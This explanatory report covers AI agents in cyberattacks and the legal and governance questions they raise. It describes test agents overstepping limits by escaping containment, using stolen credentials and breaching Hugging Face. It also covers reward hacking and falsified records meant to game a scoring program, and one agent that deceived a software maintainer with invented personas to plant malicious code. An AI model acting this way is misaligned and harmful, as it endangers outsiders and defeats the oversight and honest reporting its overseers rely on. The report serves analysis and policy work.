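All of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how typical they are. Anthropic and OpenAI can't see an attacker who connects ARTEX to DeepSeek, which the FBI says is now the usual arrangement. Reports from American AI companies therefore probably overrepresent attackers who use American models.

Investigators also detect careless attackers more often than careful ones. Google began investigating exploit_agent because its operators had left a server open to the internet, according to Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l’assaut de plusieurs sites* (2026). ARTEX can be just as easy to spot, because its web requests sometimes contain the word "artex". A competent intelligence service would remove such traces, as well as the explanatory notes and invented severity score that gave away the zero-day exploit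 in May. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says there are probably many more AI-built zero-days than Google can trace.

The bias can also make agents look more important than they are. An investigator who sees thousands of rapid requests may suspect an agent when the attacker is only using an ordinary scanning program. Companies that report these attacks often sell defences against them, and Anthropic's report on the Claude Code campaign ends by recommending AI for defence. Calling an attack the "first" means only that investigators have seen no earlier one. Someone may well have run an unattended attack before exploit_agent without leaving a server open.

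Government agencies hear from victims across many industries, and their information isn't limited to attacks using one company's models, but they publish very little about each case. The FBI's December notice lists 102 network addresses linked to the attacks but names no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Defenders can search their records for these addresses, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's 2025 report. But the addresses don't show how many attacks succeeded, what share of the work agents did, or whether "infrastructure" meant a control room or an email server.

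### Earlier than forecast

In April 2026, Rickli and Knappe expected fully autonomous attacks in one to three years. That same month, a Google executive said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Google announced exploit_agent less than seven months later, about five months before the earliest date in Rickli and Knappe's forecast.

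Agents also spread quickly beyond specialists in the months before that announcement. In September, Google wrote that "forward leaning" attackers were beginning to adopt agents. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group had published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which gives advice on how to recover from attacks with ARTEX and similar tools.

The forecast was too cautious if a fully autonomous attack only requires an agent to break into a website without human approval. But if the agent must run a long campaign against a well-defended target and choose what to do with the access, none of these cases qualifies. Even the most ambitious, the Claude Code campaign, depended on people for every major decision.

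The NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives a newer forecast that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. This forecast is ambiguous in the same way. If break-ins to office networks count, it is very likely to come true, because CISA says it has already responded to AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure organisations in the United States. It is much less certain that an agent will cut off anyone's water or electricity by the end of 2028.

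## Incidents in which agents under test attacked real systems

In July 2026, agents attacked real targets that nobody had chosen for them, whereas people intended each of the attacks made with Claude Code, exploit_agent and ARTEX. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. Two weeks later, an agent that AISI was testing tried to trick the developers of a public software project.

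### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden flag from the flawed program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct access to the internet. The company had switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

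Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. When agents could not pass honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the activity to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The investigators also cite an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. This estimate is consistent with OpenAI's count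 only if some of the recorded solutions did not use the intended flaw.

### Warnings from May onwards

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to a message board the agents had improvised, and that staff let the test continue. OpenAI's account confirms this and also describes earlier events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
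|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use strangers' exposed login keys to create a project on Hugging Face; an OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes testing |
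| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
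| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |

The trouble began in May, but agents did not spend two months attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity there in May was part of the July attack. The two may still have a common cause in training. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had a message board and internet access, and the training rewarded some agents for getting answers in unintended ways. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

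### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's containment failed on 8 July. By Wijk and colleagues' count, about 1,200 agents used the new message board over the next five days. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) overstates the number of agents that collaborated on the board, putting it in the thousands. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, but most never used the board.

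The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents could veto each other's plans, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

OpenAI writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the right flag for any task, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scoring, and about 30% for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These shares are rough because GPT-5.6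 Sol, itself one of the models in the attack, classified the agents, and the investigators had little time to check its work.

The agents expected a check that OpenAI did not run. They could have cheated and got full marks without attacking Hugging Face, by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

### Damage and discovery

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. They went from a single worker to high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

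Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered public models or the software it distributes, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later report, as saying that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was only a simulation. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the live site.

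The press and the companies differ on some details:

- The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI's technical report describes two, the Modal customer's application and a user's account at an unnamed storage service. It does not present these as a complete list, so both accounts may be right. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform.
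- The Decoder puts all 17,600 actions within two and a half days. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected this. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of attack code. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. The attack was already fading when the company cut off access on 13 July, because many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same time early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why those agents stopped.

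OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in largely by luck. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alert. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and has since paused other training and tightened its rules.

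### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller incident, but one that involved deceiving people. The report covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five may be misleading because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

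The agents reached real systems without escaping containment, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. AISI had also turned off the safeguards against hacking.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to complete its task by planting malicious code in a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

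OpenAI's agents were more hesitant about deceiving people. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for private data, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked for permission on the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical objections stopped the plan. When OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records, the reasoning the investigators saw was always about fooling the scoring program, not people.

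AISI's test was partly the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional test. If the model did believe that, it failed partly because it misunderstood its situation, but the maintainer was in the same danger either way.

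Anthropic has also reported four incidents in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner built. These are easier to excuse because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and found no others as serious.

### Unplanned means and self-chosen ends

OpenAI's testers asked for working attacks on particular programs, and the agents decided to break into Hugging Face. AISI's testers asked Mythos 5 to solve a simulated network, and it chose which software project and maintainer to target and what lies to tell. In both incidents, people supplied the goal and the agents found means that they had not been expected to use. This differs from pursuing a self-chosen end, which is a goal that no one assigned to the agent and that it pursues even when doing so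 does not help with the task.

An agent's behavior when a method stops being useful is one clue to its motive. The main coordinator among OpenAI's agents hoped to use Hugging Face's systems to swap the program it had to attack for an easier one. When other agents found no connection that would allow this, it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face, although it may simply have run out of budget. An agent with a grudge against the company would have had no reason to care whether the break-in helped with a test.

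Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could build working attacks, but they pursued a slightly different goal, a passing score. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and says that every leading language model does it. Agents also made an effort to help others with different tasks, though nobody had asked them to, and 21 of the 100 agents in the sample gave this as a reason for joining the attack. OpenAI attributes this habit to training in which agents benefited from working together. Of the agents' goals in the two incidents, helping each other came closest to one they had chosen themselves, but they were still helping each other to cheat on the same test.

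Neither incident involved an agent forming a political aim of its own, which would go much further than what these agents did. For instance, an agent asked to summarise trade statistics might decide that a foreign government should fall and start leaking that government's documents. The operator of the "Deadshot" persona wrote its political mission, and the models in the wargames were playing leaders in situations the researchers had invented.

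None of the sources cited here documents an agent forming its own political aim, but few examined that possibility. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a second-hand summary of a METR risk report, mentions no sign that agents seek long-term power. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack would have done worse in other circumstances.

An agent that uses means nobody planned is dangerous even if it has no political aims. For example, an agent looking for one country's negotiating position might break into the email of a neutral country hosting the talks, which would be a real attack on the neutral country.

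It is unclear how often this would happen outside tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use. But a state's cyber agent would be more like the agents in these tests than like a customer's programming assistant. Its operators would also want it to be persistent and have no safeguards against hacking, and they would give it very difficult tasks.

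### Accidental attacks across borders

Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July shows how an accidental attack looks to its victim. The company could tell that autonomous agents had run the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model they used or who had sent them. It reported the incident to law enforcement, and according to The Decoder, the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what its agents had done. The agents had stolen credentials and hidden their communications on public websites, as a spy would. A defender could take even their simulated destructive commands for either restraint or a rehearsal of sabotage.

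Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States and already did business with each other, so they soon shared what they knew. If the agents had instead broken into a power company in a country on bad terms with the United States, that country's government might have asked Washington on 17 July whether Americans were responsible. American officials and OpenAI would have said no, because neither knew what the agents had done. An admission four days later that the break-in was an accident would have looked like a cover story.

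AISI's incident came closer to this, because AISI is part of the British government. Its agent tried to plant malicious code in software that the public uses, and it hid behind false identities and a network that conceals the origin of internet traffic. An investigator abroad who traced this to a British state body could reasonably have concluded that Britain was attacking. AISI reduced the risk by quickly telling GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and by publishing an account of the incident.

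Without evidence, a victim has little reason to believe a claim that an attack was an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten such attacks is an accident, that operators always admit accidents, and that governments behind deliberate attacks claim an accident half the time. The chance that a claimed accident is real is then only 18% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)). If the operator also hands over detailed records, which a guilty government could fake in only 5% of deliberate attacks, the chance rises to 69% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)).

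Records of this kind may be hard to get or to trust. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, but a suspicious foreign government would have reason to doubt the other transcripts. An intelligence service would also be very reluctant to show a rival how its cyber agent works, even to prove its innocence.

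Most accidental intrusions would probably end with an apology or a police investigation. States rarely answer even deliberate cyberattacks with force, and the harm in both of these incidents was limited. The danger of escalation is greatest if an agent disrupts an essential service during a crisis, when the victim's government expects an attack and has little time to decide how to respond. OpenAI took nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems to work out that they were responsible.

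## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does across borders

A government may want compensation for an accidental attack, or the right to retaliate for a deliberate one. In both cases it has to show who is legally responsible, which takes more than identifying the attacker. Investigators might prove that a particular company's agent broke into a power station without showing that any state is legally responsible for the break-in. The rules that determine when conduct counts as the act of a state are known as legal attribution.

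The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding customary law. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, explains how international law applies to cyber operations. It isn't binding, its experts often disagreed, and, like the articles, it predates language-model agents.

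### One water utility, three operators

Suppose an agent hacks into a water utility in another country and disables the computers that run its pumps, leaving a city without tap water for two days. The state behind the agent owes reparation if the conduct is attributable to that state and breaches one of its international obligations.

If a military unit ran the agent, attribution is simple. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, and under Article 7 this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The state is therefore responsible even if the unit told the agent only to map the network. It would remain responsible even if a government argued that Article 7 covers disobedient officials and not software. The agent would then count as the unit's equipment, and a state is responsible for a missile its navy fires even if the missile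 goes off course.

The government could also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control. Article 23 rules out this plea if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a state that releases an agent known to improvise has probably done at least one of these.

By the same reasoning, Claude Mythos 5's actions against a software maintainer during AISI's tests were probably attributable to the United Kingdom, although nobody in government wanted them. Whether they breached an obligation to another state is a separate question.

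The second possible operator is a **contractor** whose agent exceeded its orders. Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and Article 7 applies to them too. Most contractors would instead fall under Article 8, which attributes private conduct to a state that instructs, directs or controls it.

Suppose the government ordered the contractor to copy the utility's maintenance records, and the agent shut down the pumps while doing so. Under the Commission's commentary, the state's responsibility then depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Switching off a monitoring computer to avoid detection looks incidental, but shutting down the pumps probably doesn't. If the state had effective control of the operation, however, it is responsible even if the contractor ignored a particular instruction.

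Effective control is hard to prove. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that American funding, training and equipment for the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all of their abuses. A government that pays a contractor but lets it run its own operations may therefore avoid responsibility. Such a government also has an incentive to put narrow orders in writing and not ask how the agent behaves.

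If a company ran the agent in a test, the agent's conduct is not attributable to any state unless a government adopts that conduct as its own. The victim would have to argue that the company's home state failed in a duty to prevent harm from its territory. The International Court of Justice held in the 1949 Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber operations with serious consequences. The Netherlands considers the duty binding in cyberspace, but the United States, home to many leading AI companies, said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation.

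Even a binding duty would depend on what the government knew. American officials could hardly have stopped the attack on Hugging Face when OpenAI did not yet know its agents were behind it. The Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures, but they thought a state's duty to stop attacks also covers those it should have known about. After repeated incidents, a government would find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

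AI agents under test have already reached foreign government systems. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and three other groups brought against five AI companies, cites an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The United States is not legally responsible for the access merely because OpenAI is American.

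The dispute over prevention affects how a victim state may respond. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures against the responsible state, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal. It may not take them against a company's home state unless that state broke a duty of its own. If the victim blames the wrong government, its countermeasures are themselves unlawful.

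### When a cyber operation is a use of force

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states. According to the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Severity matters most, but the manual also lists factors such as how directly the harm follows and whether the operation is military in character.

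If an agent poisoned a water supply and killed people, the operation would be a use of force. Wiping the water company's billing records would fall well short of that. Cutting off the water for two days is harder to classify, because the pumps may be undamaged and lawyers disagree about how to treat operations that cause no physical harm. France has said that such an operation could be a use of force.

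A state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice reserves this term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States applies it to any unlawful use of force.

An accident could also count as an armed attack. The Tallinn experts considered a spying operation that unexpectedly does serious damage to another country's infrastructure, which is close to the case of an agent that exceeds its instructions. Most of them thought the attacker's intention was irrelevant and only the scale and effects mattered. Any forceful response would still have to be necessary, which is hard to argue once the operator has switched the agent off and offered to help. If the operator can't switch it off, the danger continues, but bombing the state that released the agent might do nothing to stop the agent.

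### Civilians who launch agents in wartime

During an armed conflict, international humanitarian law protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

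*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) argues that autonomous agents don't fit the second condition. The ICRC guidance recognises two kinds of direct cause. The civilian's act may cause the harm in one step, even after a delay, as when someone lays a mine. Or the act may be "an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation", such as a drone strike in which several people have different jobs. Making or paying for weapons is too indirect, even if the attack could not happen without it.

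The paper compares three civilian hackers. The first uses a language model to help write an attack script and then runs it. The second approves each step that an agent proposes. Both participate directly in the fighting. The third gives a team of agents a goal and leaves them to run unsupervised. The agents then make a long series of decisions, so the hacker's act doesn't cause the harm in one step, and no other people take part, so there is no joint operation for the hacker to belong to. By default, the law would treat this hacker like a weapons manufacturer, whom the enemy may not target as a participant in the fighting.

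An obvious reply is that a mine or a worm also acts after its owner has left. Saito and colleagues answer that those devices carry out decisions that a person built into them, while an agent makes its own. They propose a scale for how much the person decided at launch:

| Level | What the person specifies | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing important |
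| 2 | Target and general method | The exact technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A range of targets | Targets within that range, and the method |
| 5 | An objective | Targets, method and execution |

They argue that existing law works at levels 1 and 2, is contested but manageable at levels 3 and 4, and fails at level 5. They place the third hacker at level 5, but level 4 seems to fit better because that hacker has already chosen which military logistics company to attack.

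The guidance also treats assembling a bomb's components as indirect and planting the bomb as direct. Launching an agent at a chosen military network is more like planting the bomb. The paper's argument is stronger when someone gives an agent only a broad objective. Saito and colleagues knew of no hacktivist in the war in Ukraine who had deployed such a system, but they wrote just before the release of ARTEX.

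The question concerns only whether the enemy may attack the hacker. A state that captures the hacker can try them whatever the answer, because civilians don't have a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Neither answer would excuse an attack on the water utility. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids disabling drinking water installations in order to deny civilians water.

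### California's rule against blaming the AI

Domestic courts can hold a company responsible without attributing its conduct to a state. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316) has made this easier since 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

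The law removes an excuse but doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of a claim. The defendant can present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

If a Californian company's test had disabled the foreign water utility, the utility could try to sue in California and use this rule. It would be much less likely to succeed against a foreign army, because states are usually immune from suits in other countries' courts. In 2017, a US appeals court dismissed a case brought by a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The court held that the exception to immunity for harm done in the United States did not apply, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad.

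### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and is not asking for damages.

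LASST states in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". It accuses the company of violating California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers had actual knowledge or showed "willful blindness". LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI switched off its cyber safeguards and resumed testing after staff found the agents misbehaving. But staff could have known that the agents had misused an internal service without knowing that they would break into another company.

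LASST must also show that it suffered an injury, since Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public on the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is serious, though OpenAI could argue that such briefings are part of LASST's normal work. OpenAI called the events at Hugging Face "a serious incident" but said the suit was "completely without merit".

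California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls this a public nuisance and also claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety.

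These claims largely don't depend on whether an agent's actions are legally OpenAI's, because they concern what the company itself did and said. The state doesn't have to show that it suffered an injury, but it does have to show that OpenAI's testing endangered the public and not just a few companies. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta considers critical infrastructure at risk.

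*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Some agents reached employee records at other organisations. None of the incidents the article describes cut off power or water, so the claim about infrastructure is based on what could happen.

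California is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total just $200,000, but they would be far higher if it counted every person the company allegedly misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works, which could cost it much more.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other companies' similar problems would be a weak defence if OpenAI's own testing was unsafe, but they could matter if the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. The complaint by Public Citizen and its partners names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. None of the accounts cited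 here reports a ruling in any of the three cases.

### A gap in the law, or a problem of proof

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine does harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled. Saito and colleagues see such a gap in the law of armed conflict. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find a related problem in the European Union's AI Act. They say the Act depends on regulators being able to divide responsibility among people with clearly defined roles, but many people may each contribute to what an agent does.

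In an ARTEX attack, one person wrote the scaffolding, a company trained the model, and someone else chose the goal. California's rule would stop all of them from blaming the software, but each could still argue that the others were responsible.

Others think courts can use the laws they already have. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that enforcing existing laws against AI companies was "extremely important". On this view, the main difficulty is getting evidence. The California Attorney General's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), but the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to the state's complaint. A foreign water utility seeking evidence from an AI company would probably get less, and an intelligence service would refuse to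 hand over anything.

Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting agents should log how much each user specified when launching an agent. Such a log could show whether a contractor's agent exceeded its orders. They concede that logging would not cover hackers who run agents on their own machines.

For a military unit's agent, the main difficulty is proof, because Article 4 applies regardless of intent. The gap is more serious where a rule depends on what a person knew or intended. Perfect records of the Hugging Face attack might show that nobody at OpenAI knew about it in time, which would weaken LASST's claim under the computer crime law. Similarly, an officer who told an agent only to map a water utility might lack the intent required for a war crime. The officer's state would then owe compensation, but no court could convict anyone.

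Victims of a catastrophe could also win in court and still receive only a fraction of their losses because the defendant can't pay. The Platkin LLP complaint cites a November filing in which Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the entire insurance industry to cover.

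## Measures proposed and adopted to govern these agents

Lawsuits over AI agents begin only after someone has suffered harm, so governments and developers have also looked for ways to prevent attacks or limit the damage. These measures apply to states, companies that build models, the agents themselves, or the infrastructure that agents might attack. In early December 2026, most were voluntary or still proposals.

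### Human control of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| Country | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use (2026) |
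| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) |
| China | People must take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons must be under human control (2025) |
| Britain | People will keep political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however its strategic systems use AI (2022) |
| France | People will control all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (2022) |
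| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports human control of decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

These pledges are voluntary, and some cover much more than others. The American and French wording covers the information that leaders receive, so a person would still check warnings, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. India's wording covers only the decision, so a government could keep that pledge and still let an AI system determine whether an attack had begun. The Soviet Perimeter system would arguably have complied with it, because an officer in a bunker made the final choice.

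SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human oversight. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, the European Leadership Network, a think tank, proposes as a minimum standard that leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

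Time may be the hardest of these to guarantee. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. Even a president who personally approves every launch could have only a few minutes to question a machine's advice.

A group of Nobel laureates has called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. On 4 December, at a UN conference that all nine nuclear powers boycotted, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged those powers to keep their weapons under human control, according to Lederer (2026), *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

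Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that a treaty reached now would stay relevant even if AI changes quickly, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. That may be true of nuclear forces, but the argument is less convincing for military agents in general, because the US Department of War wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

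### Talks at the United Nations

Talks on other autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules either. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked negotiations on a binding treaty. The parties instead asked a group of government experts to draft an agreement during 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

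Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

Even a binding agreement might not cover an agent that hacks a water company, because the talks concern lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Dubber and Lazar criticize this debate for concentrating on physical machines.

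A separate UN forum, the Global Mechanism, deals with cyberattacks and international security. It held its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (UNIDIR, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the forum as permanent and open. It reports that governments called AI a force multiplier that speeds up attacks and lets attackers with fewer resources take part. One of the forum's two working groups, led by Australia and Egypt, will study new threats to critical infrastructure. But participants wanted to avoid repeating discussions of AI governance held elsewhere in the UN, so both sets of talks could leave out attack agents.

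Participants in the July meeting also discussed a directory of contacts, which a government can use to find whom to call in another country after a cyberattack. A directory would be useful after an accidental attack by an agent. The official who answers may know nothing about the attack but could still pass on evidence from the victim, such as a list of stolen credentials like those that led OpenAI to its own agents.

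### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

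The compact is only a proposal. AISI plans to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

If OpenAI had promptly reported its agents' message board to an outside body in June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, someone with no stake in finishing the test could have argued for stopping it.

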